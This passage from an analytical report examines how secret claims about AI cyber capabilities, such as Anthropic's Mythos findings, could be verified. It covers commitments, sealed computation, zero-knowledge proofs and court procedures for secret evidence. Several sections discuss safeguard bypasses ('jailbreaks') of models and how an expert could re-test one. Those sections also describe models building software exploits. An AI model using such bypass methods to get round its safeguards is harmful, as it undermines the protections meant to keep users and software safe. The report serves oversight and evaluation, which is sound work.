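Several security companies tested whether existing models could find the flaws that Anthropic had described. The best-known test is by Stanislav Fort, founder of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the piece of code that contained each flaw, along with some background, and asked about security problems. All eight found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, one of Anthropic's main examples. The smallest model cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments). Only one of the eight fully worked out a subtler 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

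Anthropic's model had to find these flaws in large bodies of code, whereas Fort gave the models he tested the relevant function. In the OpenBSD prompt, he also told them to consider the numerical wraparound that causes the flaw. Fort acknowledges these limits and says he did not test whether the models could build a working attack.

At a reader's suggestion, Fort added a control by giving several of the models the repaired FreeBSD code. Three of them, including the smallest, wrongly called it vulnerable in all three runs. Their correct answers on the original code are therefore almost no evidence that they can detect the flaw, because they would have given the same answer without it. Another model, GPT-OSS-120b, was right every time on both versions, and was also the one that solved the OpenBSD problem. The experiment therefore shows that at least one cheap model can analyse such code well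 once someone has found the right place to look.

Other companies gave the models less help, with conflicting results. For Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, researchers gave five models the whole file and asked each one eight times to find the vulnerability. None correctly identified the FreeBSD or OpenBSD flaw, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*. But Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 found both flaws and GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD one. Semgrep had also tested both models, so the difference presumably comes from the instructions and tools each company gave them.

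AISLE then stopped using hand-picked code. Its *System Over Model* reports that the company's scanner repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw while searching a whole codebase, even with very small models, and also found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. AISLE apparently did not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw this way.

A tester looking for a published flaw has the advantage of knowing when to stop and which of the model's many warnings to believe. Carlini and colleagues say that the successful run on OpenBSD cost under $50, but that it was one of about a thousand runs costing almost $20,000 in total. A fairer comparison would give every model the same budget and the same unexamined software, and count both new flaws and false alarms.

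People with access to Mythos Preview compared it with other models more directly. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known browser flaws into attacks, Mythos Preview took full control in 16 to 18 of 41 cases and GPT-5.5 in one or two. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, got only one low-severity flaw from a Mythos scan and called the model a marketing stunt. Firefox's developers credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the 423 security flaws they fixed in April. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked it 15th of 17 at finding one kind of website flaw, though Semgrep scored it by a different method from the others and ran it in a product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once.

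Most of this evidence comes from sources with a commercial interest in what it shows. AISLE benefits if customers believe that the system around a model matters more than the model. Semgrep sells code-scanning products, so it benefits from showing that public models fail with a simple prompt and that Mythos Preview is unimpressive without such products. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that Bruce Schneier, a prominent critic of Anthropic's claims who relied on AISLE's tests, is apparently an adviser to AISLE. Anthropic benefits from a reputation for having the most powerful model.

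Anthropic's claim about building attacks looks stronger than its claim about finding flaws. Even Fort thinks building the most elaborate attacks may require a model like Mythos Preview. None of these tests can show that withholding the model was right, because that also depends on how quickly defenders would patch their software and how soon attackers would get a comparable model.

### Committing to a document before releasing it

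A *cryptographic commitment* lets a holder prove later that it had a particular document at a particular time. Suppose the US Commerce Department had finished a secret evaluation of Fable 5 at noon on 12 June, a few hours before its order reached Anthropic. It could have made a commitment in this way:

1. The department generates a long random number, *r*, and joins it to the text of the evaluation, *m*.
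2. It puts the combined file through a *hash function*, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code. The result is *c* = H(*r*, *m*).
3. It publishes *c* at noon, somewhere that outsiders will copy it.
4. Months later, it gives *m* and *r* to a judge, or to everyone if the evaluation is no longer sensitive.
5. The judge computes the hash again and compares it with *c*.

If the codes match, the department had this exact text by noon on 12 June. Changing a single comma would have produced a different code. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. With the version of SHA-3 that Anthropic used in April, it would take about 2¹¹² attempts to find two matching files by trying files at random.

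The random number keeps the text secret even if the text is easy to guess. If the department committed to either "the bypass works" or "the bypass does not work" without adding a random number, anyone could hash both sentences and see which one matched the commitment. With a random number of 256 binary digits, an outsider would have 2²⁵⁶ possibilities to try for each sentence.

This would have been an easy way to support export-control chief Jeffrey Kessler's claim that the department's order rested on an evaluation of the risks. But a matching code would not show that the evaluation was true or complete. The department could also have committed to two conflicting evaluations, one concluding that the model was dangerous and the other that it was safe, and then released whichever it needed.

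A public register helps with rival reports if the holder lists every commitment there and accounts for each one. A reviewer could also pick entries at random and ask to read them in confidence. The published hashes would expose any change the holder then made to those entries.

### Anthropic's hashes and how many it has opened

Carlini and colleagues included at least 15 hashes in their April post, covering flaws and attacks that they could not yet describe. The targets included web browsers, the Linux kernel and cryptography software. They promised to replace each hash with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's makers, which meant 20 August for a flaw reported on the day of the post. They concede in a footnote that a hash does not show what a file contains, and that the file could even be empty.

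On 23 May, the post still showed the hashes. By then, Anthropic had started a much larger public ledger. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), sent to a security mailing list the morning after the ledger's launch, quoted a total of 1,596 reported vulnerabilities across 281 projects. The ledger uses a longer version of SHA-3 and a standard format for each finding, so outsiders cannot look up the April hashes in it directly. Neither the ledger's summary page nor the outside reviews of it give the number of April hashes that Anthropic has opened.

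Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, has followed the ledger. *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the ledger had 27 fixed and published findings on 9 June, and ten unopened ones that were past Anthropic's usual 90-day limit. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that it had 2,736 entries by about the start of September, 202 of them marked as fixed. Anthropic names a project only when it opens an entry, and Garrity could count the projects behind those 202, so Anthropic had opened at least 7% of the ledger. By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, but Anthropic (2026) does not say how many it has opened.

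Anyone can check an opened entry by downloading the file behind it, computing the file's hash and comparing it with the published one. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what the file contains, including the project, the location of the flaw, a technical description and a hash of the code that demonstrates it. It doesn't mention a random number, but this is probably harmless because someone who could guess the whole file would already know all about the flaw.

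The dates are less reliable than the texts. Anthropic takes each entry's "date committed" from its own records and says this date can be earlier than when it computed or published the hash. A sceptic should therefore date each entry from the earliest copy of the ledger, saved by an outsider, that contains its hash.

Garrity also found 245 withdrawn entries and two duplicates, so Anthropic had dropped more findings than it had shown to be fixed. Anthropic may withdraw an entry because the finding was wrong, because the flaw was already known, or because someone edited the record and created a new hash. If it withdraws an entry before opening it, outsiders see only the hash and the date, so they can't tell which reason applied. But Anthropic never removes hashes from the ledger, so it can't hide how many entries it has withdrawn.

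People have to examine the findings to provide evidence that they are true. According to Anthropic's November figures, outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. Anthropic engages these firms and prioritises findings that look serious, so the rate may not hold for the unreviewed findings. The firms agreed with Claude's severity ratings 88% of the time, but of the 302 findings Claude rated critical, they rated only 170 critical and most of the others high.

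Software maintainers, who do not work for Anthropic, gave lower severity ratings than Claude did. Among findings rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity. Anthropic says maintainers often apply rules specific to their projects, which may explain some of the gap. By November, the maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic clearly found many real flaws, but its April claim of thousands of high- and critical-severity ones depends a lot on whose ratings a reader accepts.

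### Running a test inside a sealed computer

Sometimes both sides need to keep something secret. A government laboratory may have a secret set of attack tasks that it doesn't want a developer to train on, while the developer doesn't want to hand over its model's weights. A *trusted execution environment*, a part of a chip that keeps its contents secret even from the computer's owner, could let them run the test without revealing the tasks or the weights to each other.

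The two sides first write and inspect a program that runs a model on the tasks and outputs only the score and hashes of the weights and tasks. They load the program onto the chip, which signs a hash of it with a key stored in the hardware, so each side can confirm that the agreed program is running. The developer then sends the weights and the laboratory sends the tasks, both encrypted so that only that program can read them.

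The result shows that a particular model got this score on a particular set of tasks. But the developer might have supplied a weaker model than the one in dispute. If the model is already on the market, an inspector can check the hash against the weights on the company's servers. For a withheld model, the developer would have to commit to the weights beforehand, ideally as soon as training ended. The method also can't improve a bad test, and anyone who extracted the chip's key could forge its signature.

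Scher and Thiergart note that some of Nvidia's AI chips support this kind of sealed computation. They expected simple versions of such tests to become available soon, but warned in 2024 that existing chips might not withstand a determined attack by a powerful state. A lower standard of security may be enough for a dispute between an American company and its own government.

Sealed computation could have helped with two of the disputes already described. A sealed program could have run Amazon's method against the June version of Fable 5 without giving Amazon the weights. It could also have run any further tests that the government wanted to keep secret without revealing them to Anthropic. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could not use the main model because OpenAI had locked it away. METR might have been able to send tests to a sealed copy instead, although a program that lets a model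 act on a computer network is much harder to inspect and contain than one that outputs a score.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and nuclear warheads

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston applied the idea to physical inspections in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Under a disarmament treaty, an inspector needs to know that an object due to be dismantled is a real warhead, but the country that owns it will not reveal the design.

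A game with marbles shows how such a proof can work. Alice has two cups with the same number of marbles and wants to convince Bob of this without revealing the number. She secretly puts marbles in two buckets so that emptying a cup into either one will bring it to 100. If each cup has 30 marbles, each bucket gets 70. Bob chooses which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts the marbles in both buckets. He finds 100 in each but doesn't learn how many were in the cups.

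If the cups held different numbers, Alice could prepare a matching bucket for each, but half the time Bob would pair them wrongly and get a total other than 100. Repeating the game with freshly filled buckets cuts her chance of going undetected to 1 in 32 after five rounds and about 1 in 1,000 after ten.

In the warhead scheme, neutrons take the place of the marbles. The owner sends neutrons through a reference warhead and through the object under inspection, and detectors behind each object count how many pass through at every point. The inspector could work out the design from these counts alone, so the owner preloads the detectors with the complement of the expected counts, and the inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors goes with which object. If the two objects match, every detector ends up at the same total, apart from random noise, and the inspector sees a blank image. If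 someone has removed or replaced material in one of them, part of the image will not be blank.

The scheme proves only that the two objects match, so the inspector still needs a reason to believe that the reference is a real warhead. One solution is to take the reference from a randomly chosen missile on active duty, since a country is unlikely to arm its own missiles with fakes. In 2016, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues demonstrated the matching scheme in a laboratory, using arrangements of metal cubes and no nuclear material.

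For AI, the secret is usually the model's weights. A developer can commit to the weights, give the model a question, and produce a mathematical proof that those weights gave the answer. A reviewer can check the proof without seeing the weights. *zkLLM* (Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, 2024) reports producing such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. But AISI allowed each attack simulation up to 100 million tokens, and a proof of a whole simulation would also have to cover everything the simulated network did in response.

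A proof about the committed weights does not show that they belong to the model the developer withheld, much as a test against a reference warhead does not show that the reference is real. Inspectors can address this by taking the reference warhead from a missile on active duty. Similarly, a reviewer could ask for a commitment to the model that the company's own engineers use every day.

### Which claims about AI these methods suit

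These methods work best on narrow claims about a document or a computation. A claim that a restriction was necessary still needs ordinary argument, even if some of the facts behind it can be verified without disclosing the evidence.

| Claim | Suitable method | What the reviewer still takes on trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials wrote their evaluation before the order | Commitment | The evaluation is accurate and has no secret rival | Anthropic uses commitments for software flaws; an agency could do the same |
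| A withheld model is better at cyberattacks than public models | Replication by a trusted tester | The tester is competent and had the right version | In use |
| A secret attack method works on a model with secret weights | Sealed computation | The hardware is secure and the weights are the right ones | Proposal |
| A particular answer came from a particular model | Zero-knowledge proof | The company really uses that model | Research demonstration |
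| A company has stopped large training runs | Accounting for the use of its chips | The company has no undeclared chips | Proposal |
| No milder measure would have worked | None of these | – | Needs records and argument |

The claim that training has stopped matters because developers now announce pauses, as OpenAI did in September. Scher and Thiergart describe how an inspector could check it. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 AI chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The company declares what the chips did, and the inspector checks the declaration, for example by repeating parts of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. If the inspector can account for 7 million chip-hours, the remaining 200,000 are too few for a forbidden training run that would need at least a million. The calculation fails if the company can train on chips elsewhere, or if a more efficient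 method lets the run fit within those 200,000 chip-hours.

Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed would need years of research before anyone could use them. They also thought that more physical access, such as inspections of data centres, could often make up for missing technology. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues likewise combine technical devices on or near the chips with human methods such as whistleblower programmes, and warn that many of the devices have not yet been built or tested under attack. A court or regulator that can order a domestic company to admit inspectors needs much less of this technology than rival states would.

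Scher and Thiergart also suggested that an AI system trusted by both sides could read secret material and report only its conclusion. Anthropic has tried something similar on itself. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a draft risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model's review, completed in 24 minutes, called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident instead of describing it less specifically. Anthropic published these criticisms.

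Using an AI model as the reviewer is a promising way to search more records than any human team could read, and the model's criticisms suggest that the review was more than a formality. But Anthropic trained the model, wrote its instructions, controlled its access and decided to publish the result. Anthropic could make the next review more convincing by using another company's model, publishing a hash of the instructions beforehand, and letting an outside evaluator check which records the model received.

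## In-camera review and the loss of the opposing side

Courts have long handled evidence they cannot publish by having a judge read it in private. This needs no sealed computers or hash functions, and the judge can read a whole file instead of checking one narrow claim. But the opposing party usually cannot see the evidence or reply to it, even though that party often knows the facts best and has the strongest reason to look for mistakes.

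### How a private review works

The details vary by country and statute, but a review usually has five steps:

1. The holder claims secrecy. It identifies the documents and explains what harm disclosure would do. For a US claim of *state secrets privilege*, the government's right to keep military and similar secrets out of a lawsuit, the head of the department must make the claim personally.
2. The holder gives the documents to the court in private, often with a redacted version for the other side.
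3. The judge reads the documents in camera. If the judge has questions, only the holder's lawyers are there to answer them, so the session is ex parte too.
4. The judge decides what the other side will get. This may be nothing, a redacted document or a *gist*, which is a summary of the secret evidence for the person or company it counts against.
5. The judge rules. Any discussion of the secret evidence may go into a closed part of the judgment, which the excluded party never reads.

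Sometimes the judge reads the documents only to decide whether they should stay secret. If a claim of state secrets privilege succeeds, normally neither side can use the documents. Under other rules, the judge reads the documents to decide the case itself, so they can support the government's case even though its opponent has never seen them. An undetected mistake in the documents can then decide who wins.

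Judges also have several ways to handle a secrecy claim, and these differ in the mistakes they are likely to catch.

| What the judge does | Mistakes this can catch | Mistakes it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the claim without reading the evidence | An implausible claim | A false description of the document |
| Reads the evidence alone | Contradictions in the file; needless secrecy | Errors that only the other side or a specialist would notice |
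| Reads it with a special advocate's help | Weak reasoning; gaps in the evidence | Errors that only the excluded party could explain |
| Reads it with a technical expert's help | Bad tests; wrong conclusions from good tests | Relevant documents that the holder left out |
| Gives the other side a gist | Allegations that the other side can disprove | Errors in details that the gist omits |
| Decides on the public evidence alone | Errors in that evidence | A good or bad reason that appears only in the secret evidence |

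### Accepting the claim without looking

In October 1948, an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. Three civilian engineers were among the dead. Their widows sued and asked for the accident report, but the Air Force refused to show it even to the trial judge, who ruled for the widows. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling six to three in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). It held that a judge must be satisfied that disclosure carries a reasonable danger to national security, but should not insist on reading the document if the circumstances already show that danger. The Court also noted that the Air Force had offered to let the widows' lawyers question the surviving crew.

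The widows then settled for a total of $170,000, according to the ABA Journal. The Air Force declassified the report in 1996, and it revealed little about the plane's mission. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press says the papers mentioned secret electronic gear without giving details and otherwise described the negligence that caused the crash. The committee concludes that the military's sworn statements to the court were false.

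In 2005, a federal appeals court rejected the families' claim that the government had committed fraud on the court. The judges thought the officials could have meant that the report would reveal how the bomber itself worked, not just its secret equipment. This reading is possible, but it doesn't explain why the trial judge could not have read the report. In a book described by the Federation of American Scientists, the constitutional scholar Louis Fisher argues that the Supreme Court could have sent the report for in-camera review. A judge would probably have needed only a few hours to remove the references to the equipment and release the passages about the cause of the crash.

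American courts have not settled when a judge must examine secret evidence. In *Fazaga*, a case brought by Muslims in California who accuse the FBI of spying on them because of their religion, the government asked for dismissal because its defence depended on state secrets. An appeals court held that the government must first show that this defence is valid. According to the plaintiffs' *FBI v Fazaga Brief in Opposition* (2025), the trial judge was to consider ways to check this, including reading the secret evidence privately. The Justice Department objected that this would seriously weaken the state secrets privilege.

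The Supreme Court vacated the Ninth Circuit's ruling on 6 April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case*, 2026). It told the trial court to reconsider the case because of "recent factual developments" (Mealey's, *High Court Sends FBI's State Secrets Privilege Case Back To District Court*, 2026), so it left open whether a judge must test a secret defence before dismissing a claim because of it.

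### An error that secrecy hid for eight years

Rahinah Ibrahim was a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. In November 2004, an FBI agent filling in a form about her was supposed to tick the watchlists she should *not* be on. He misread the instructions and ticked the lists he wanted her on, leaving the box for the No Fly list blank, which put her on that list. According to the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Rahinah Ibrahim v. US Dept. of Homeland Security* (2019), police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport in January 2005 and held her for about two hours. The State Department revoked her visa that month, and the government never let her return to the United States, even for her own trial.

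Ibrahim sued in January 2006. Two weeks later, an official recorded that she did not qualify for the No Fly list and had no connection to terrorism, but the government resisted telling her so for another seven years. In April 2013, Attorney General Eric Holder swore that disclosing the information she wanted could cause "significant harm to national security", according to The Intercept (2014).

The trial judge, William Alsup, read the disputed documents one by one, mostly in camera and ex parte. He accepted the state secrets claim for nearly all the classified documents. He rejected most of the government's other privilege claims over the unclassified ones and ordered it to release Ibrahim's watchlist history. The government admitted in May 2013 that it had put her on the No Fly list by mistake. Her lawyers learned how the mistake had happened only in September, when they questioned the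 agent under oath.

Alsup had to read the material in private to separate the real secrets from the rest. But he could hardly have found the agent's mistake by reading the form, because it would have looked the same if the agent had really wanted to stop Ibrahim flying. Someone had to ask the agent what he had meant. However, any judge who read the official's note from 2006 would have seen that something was wrong, so an earlier private review might have saved Ibrahim several years.

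The error also spread from the form into other agencies' databases, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the court's findings. A State Department official who was about to revoke a stack of visas, including Ibrahim's, wrote that the files contained "virtually no derogatory information", but he decided to treat the opening of an investigation as a sufficient reason. A judge who later saw that both the FBI and the State Department distrusted Ibrahim might have thought they had reached that conclusion independently. A reviewer could make the same mistake if several agencies warned about an AI model based on one company's report.

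The government denies that it abused the secrecy rules. The Justice Department (2019) argued that it had accurately described the law on the privilege throughout, and that the trial judge had found no bad faith. The appeals court held that the judge had examined bad faith too narrowly and told him to reconsider it, though three of the eleven judges dissented on this point. Holder's oath may also have been true of some documents. In 2009, officials put Ibrahim on a watchlist again under a secret exception to the usual standard, and the government says the reasons are state secrets. A secrecy claim can be valid for these documents and still delay the discovery of a mistake in others.

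### How often one-sided applications contain errors

The best evidence of how common such errors are comes from audits of applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a US court that approves the surveillance of suspected foreign agents. Only the government appears before it, and the targets can rarely challenge the evidence later. In 2000, the court complained of errors in 75 applications. The FBI responded by requiring its agents to keep a file of documents supporting every factual statement in an application.

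In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general reported on four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI's FISA Applications* reports a total of 17 significant errors or omissions. Judges had approved all four applications, but the department later concluded that at least two had lacked the evidence needed to show probable cause, the legal standard for surveillance. The inspector general had chosen to investigate a controversial case, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary ones.

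The DOJ Office of the Inspector General then looked at a wider sample. Its *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) covers applications from October 2014 to September 2019. Auditors visited eight FBI offices, chose 29 applications and compared each factual statement with the supporting file. FBI lawyers then searched more widely for errors and missing support.

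| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Applications about US persons in the period | 3,399 |
| Applications in the sample | 29 |
| Applications whose original file the FBI could not find | 4 |
| Errors the Justice Department reported to the court | 209, in 27 applications |
| Errors the department judged material | 4, in 3 applications |
| Other statements with inadequate support in the file, though the FBI found support elsewhere | 209 |
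| Missing or incomplete files in the FBI's later inventory | At least 183, for more than 7,000 applications |

A material error is one that could influence the court's decision on probable cause. In one such error, the FBI told the court that a target had expressed support for an organisation but left out evidence that the target had said this to provoke the police. The Justice Department concluded that none of the 209 errors undermined the court's findings of probable cause. Lawfare likewise describes them as mostly technical mistakes that did not affect any ruling.

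The low number of material errors is only limited reassurance, because the department that submitted the applications decided which errors were material and the inspector general took no position on those decisions. In one error that the department called non-material, the FBI said that a target was returning from the country whose spying concerned it, but the file named a country on another continent, a discrepancy that a defence lawyer would certainly have challenged.

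The audit could also have missed important problems because the auditors were not looking for relevant facts that the FBI had left out, and such omissions were a large part of what went wrong in the Page case. The auditors chose the 29 applications by judgement, not at random, so nobody can use them to estimate how many of the 3,399 applications contained errors.

The audits show that officials who expect no opponent make many factual errors, even under a rule requiring "scrupulously accurate" applications. Even the most careful judge would have missed most of these errors, because the judges saw the applications but not the supporting files. The auditors did not compare these applications with evidence from contested cases, so the audits don't show how much an opposing lawyer would have helped.

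There is a little evidence that an outside critic helps. After the report on Page, the surveillance court appointed a legal adviser to assess the FBI's reform plans. The adviser called them insufficient, and the government then agreed to further changes, such as having field office agents swear to the applications.

Judges who review a restriction on an AI system could borrow the FBI's rule and require officials to keep a source for every factual statement in a secret submission. They could then use the auditors' method and check a random sample of statements against the sources. This would catch misquoted test results and wrong dates, but not omissions.

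### The least that the other side must learn

A gist gives the excluded party something to answer. Courts in Britain and the European Union have ruled on how much it must contain.

The British case *AF (No 3)* concerned control orders, which placed curfews and other limits on terrorism suspects without a trial. In 2009, the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that the government may conceal its sources, but a suspect must learn enough about the allegations to give effective instructions to the lawyer representing his interests in the closed hearing. If he hears only general assertions, and the government's case depends decisively on secret evidence, the hearing is unfair however strong that evidence is.

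Lord Phillips, the senior judge, answered the objection that disclosure is pointless when the secret evidence is overwhelming. He said that a suspicion may rest on misunderstood facts that the suspect could explain innocently. Another objection is that disclosing an allegation can itself expose a source, for example if only three people attended a meeting. Under the ruling, the government may refuse to disclose in such a case, but it may then lose the order. Lord Hoffmann agreed with the result only because a European human rights ruling bound him, and he feared that the European ruling would destroy the system of control orders. The government later revoked AF's order instead of disclosing more.

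British courts do not apply this minimum in every case. In 2011, the Supreme Court declined to require it in a dispute over an official's security clearance, but in 2015 the Court of Appeal applied it to financial restrictions on an Iranian bank. A developer facing a ban that threatened its business would presumably argue that its case was closer to the bank's.

The EU case, *Kadi II*, concerned Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because a United Nations committee had linked him to terrorism. In 2013, the EU's Court of Justice held that judges must check whether at least one of the reasons for such a measure has a solid factual basis. Once Kadi disputed the reasons, the authority had to support them, and he did not have to prove his innocence. If the authority would not show evidence even to the judges, they had to decide without it.

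If the authority does show the judges secret evidence, the judges first decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it is, they can give the other side a summary, and they must consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because the other side could not answer it. Kadi won his case, in which most of the allegations were specific enough for him to answer. He had answered those in detail, and the authorities had produced no evidence to support them.

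In the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes a phone warning that gave no details, which falls well short of what *AF (No 3)* requires. A better gist would have given the affected version, the kind of task the bypass made possible, and the date of the government's own test. Anthropic could then have searched its logs and tried to repeat the result, while the government kept the exact prompts and any intelligence source secret.

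### Special advocates

A *special advocate* is a security-cleared lawyer who argues for the excluded party in closed hearings. The advocate can talk freely with that party before reading the secret evidence. After that, the advocate normally needs the court's permission to communicate with the party about the case, and the government learns of the request.

Britain's Justice and Security Act 2013 extended this system to civil claims in general. Tomkins's *Justice and Security in the United Kingdom* compares it with public interest immunity, an older doctrine under which a sensitive document is excluded from the case. Under the 2013 act's *closed material procedure*, the government can rely on the document without showing it to the other side. The special advocate is supposed to make up for some of this unfairness.

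Special advocates can challenge the evidence and argue that some of it need not be secret, but they have long complained that the system limits what they can achieve. When the government proposed the new law in 2011, a group of them called closed procedures inherently unfair. They said they could not in practice call their own evidence, the government disclosed material too late, and they had no searchable collection of earlier closed judgments. In 2021, 33 advocates made a joint submission to the official review of the act. One of them writes in *Secret Justice* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021) that the group had experience of every case under the act.

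The review was slow. Parliament had required one as soon as practicable after five years, which meant after June 2018. According to the UK government, Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, began in February 2021 and finished that December. His report, the UK government's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure*, came out in late 2022. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021) notes that in December 2021 the government had still not published its submission to him, even though the advocates had replied to it. The government did not respond to his report until 2024.

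In that response, the UK government says Ouseley made it very clear that closed procedures properly balance fair and open justice against national security. At least some advocates were dissatisfied with the government's plans. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024) writes that he will take new cases only if the government implements Ouseley's recommendations, and that open-ended promises are not enough.

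Neither side is neutral, since the advocates want better support and ministers want to keep a procedure that helps them defend claims. But the advocates have first-hand experience of closed hearings, and their complaint about evidence is especially serious for AI cases. Suppose a secret report describes how testers bypassed a model's safeguards. A barrister may not think to ask whether the testers had left the safety filters on. The developer's engineers would ask this at once, but the advocate can't show them the report. A special advocate in an AI case would therefore also need a security-cleared technical expert.

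### Deciding without the secret evidence

A court can also decide a case without the secret evidence. A 2024 US law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to the American market. When TikTok challenged the law, the government filed classified evidence with the court and gave the company a redacted version. TikTok objected and suggested that the court appoint a special master, an official who helps a court with particular tasks. Lawfare quotes TikTok's argument that this could "mitigate the prejudice" of one-sided evidence.

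The D.C. Circuit (2024) let the government file classified material but said it relied only on the public filings in upholding the TikTok law, so it did not need to decide whether to appoint a special master. The Supreme Court did much the same in January 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Classified Evidence in the Tiktok Case* (2025) quotes the majority's statement that it had decided without reference to the classified evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this, writing that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns".

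TikTok therefore had a chance to answer everything the courts said they relied on. Readers can check the judges' reasoning against the same documents, though they have to trust that any judge who read the classified material could ignore it. The approach also gives governments a reason to declassify as much as they safely can.

It worked partly because the appeals judges thought the case depended on few disputed facts. For example, TikTok said the American company Oracle could review its source code, and the government doubted the review would be good enough. The judges called this a disagreement about judgement, not fact, and said they would have reached the same result even if TikTok had been right about every supposed factual dispute. A court that had to decide whether a particular bypass worked could not have avoided the evidence so easily.

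### The US rule on secret evidence about suppliers

In section 1327 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code, Congress prescribed one-sided review for some restrictions on technology suppliers. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit used this section to review the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. A company that federal agencies exclude on that ground has 60 days after notice to file a petition, and only that court can hear it.

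The government must file an administrative record with the court. The company gets the unclassified parts unless a privilege or another law protects them. Only the judges see classified information, sensitive security information, privileged law enforcement information, certain surveillance material and anything else the law protects. The court must keep all of this under seal, including any that the judges cite in their decision. Under the statute, this material may "in no event" go to the company or the public. When the case is over, the court returns the record and every copy to the government.

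The judges can set an exclusion aside if it is arbitrary, unconstitutional, beyond the agency's powers or procedurally improper. They can also set one aside if it lacks "substantial support" in the record as a whole or in the classified information. This wording suggests that classified evidence alone can be enough to uphold an exclusion.

The record may also be one-sided. Section 1327 limits it to the information that the official "relied upon", whereas an administrative record normally includes contrary evidence as well. An official who had two conflicting assessments of a model might rely on the alarming one and leave the other out. The excluded company would not know that either existed, so it could not ask for the missing one. The judges should therefore ask the government whether it has contrary evidence.

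The statute provides for neither a gist nor a special advocate, and its ban on releasing protected information makes even a short gist difficult. The text does not obviously rule out a cleared adviser who works for the court, since that adviser is neither the petitioner nor the public. Congress was a little less strict about the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Under 2024 amendments, the government *may* submit classified evidence privately, but it must give a justification for every company on the public part of the list. Section 1327 expires at the end of 2033, so Congress will have an occasion to reconsider it.

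### When the secret evidence is a test of an AI system

A judge who reads a witness statement alone can use ordinary experience to decide whether it makes sense. Most judges have no such experience with reports on jailbreaks. They may not know whether twenty attempts are enough, whether the testers used the version on sale, or whether a cheaper model can do the same thing. The developer could tell them, so excluding the developer does more damage than excluding a party who knows nothing about the government's evidence.

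On the other hand, a test of a model is often repeatable, whereas a judge cannot rerun an informant's conversation. If the developer has kept the version in dispute, an expert working for the court can try the method on it. Suppose that a secret report says that a bypass makes a model write working attacks on software. The expert should:

- get the exact model, along with the filters and instructions that surrounded it at the time;
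- try the method many times and count every attempt, including the failures;
- give the same tasks to the model without the bypass, and to other public models;
- run each attack in an isolated computer to see whether it works.

The comparisons matter because a result can look impressive for the wrong reason. In Fort's test, some of the cheap models also reported the flaw in the code after it had been fixed.

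How much the expert can conclude also depends on the number of attempts. If the bypass really works half the time, ten attempts would all fail only about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰), so the expert could safely reject the report's claim after ten failures. But if it works 5% of the time, ten attempts would all fail about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The expert would need 59 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate was below 5%. A low success rate may still matter, because an attacker can keep trying.

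The court could also give the developer a useful gist of the expert's results without revealing the prompts. It could disclose that the method produced working attacks in 14 of 40 attempts, while the best public model succeeded in 2 of 40 on the same tasks. The developer could then suggest further tests or offer an innocent explanation, such as that the testers had used a special account with fewer filters.

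US trial judges can already appoint their own experts under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. But the expert must tell the parties what he or she finds, and the parties can question the expert, so the judge would have to limit the answers to protect the secrets. An appeals court reviewing an exclusion under section 1327 has less freedom to use an expert. It judges the decision on what the official relied upon, so new test results may not count as evidence for or against it. An expert could still explain the existing report to the judges and point out what the testers failed to check.

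A suitable expert may be hard to find, because they need a security clearance, skill in testing AI models, and no significant ties to either side. Many people with that skill work for AI companies, their rivals or the government, and even METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models during its investigation there. The judge should at least tell both sides who the expert is and let them object.

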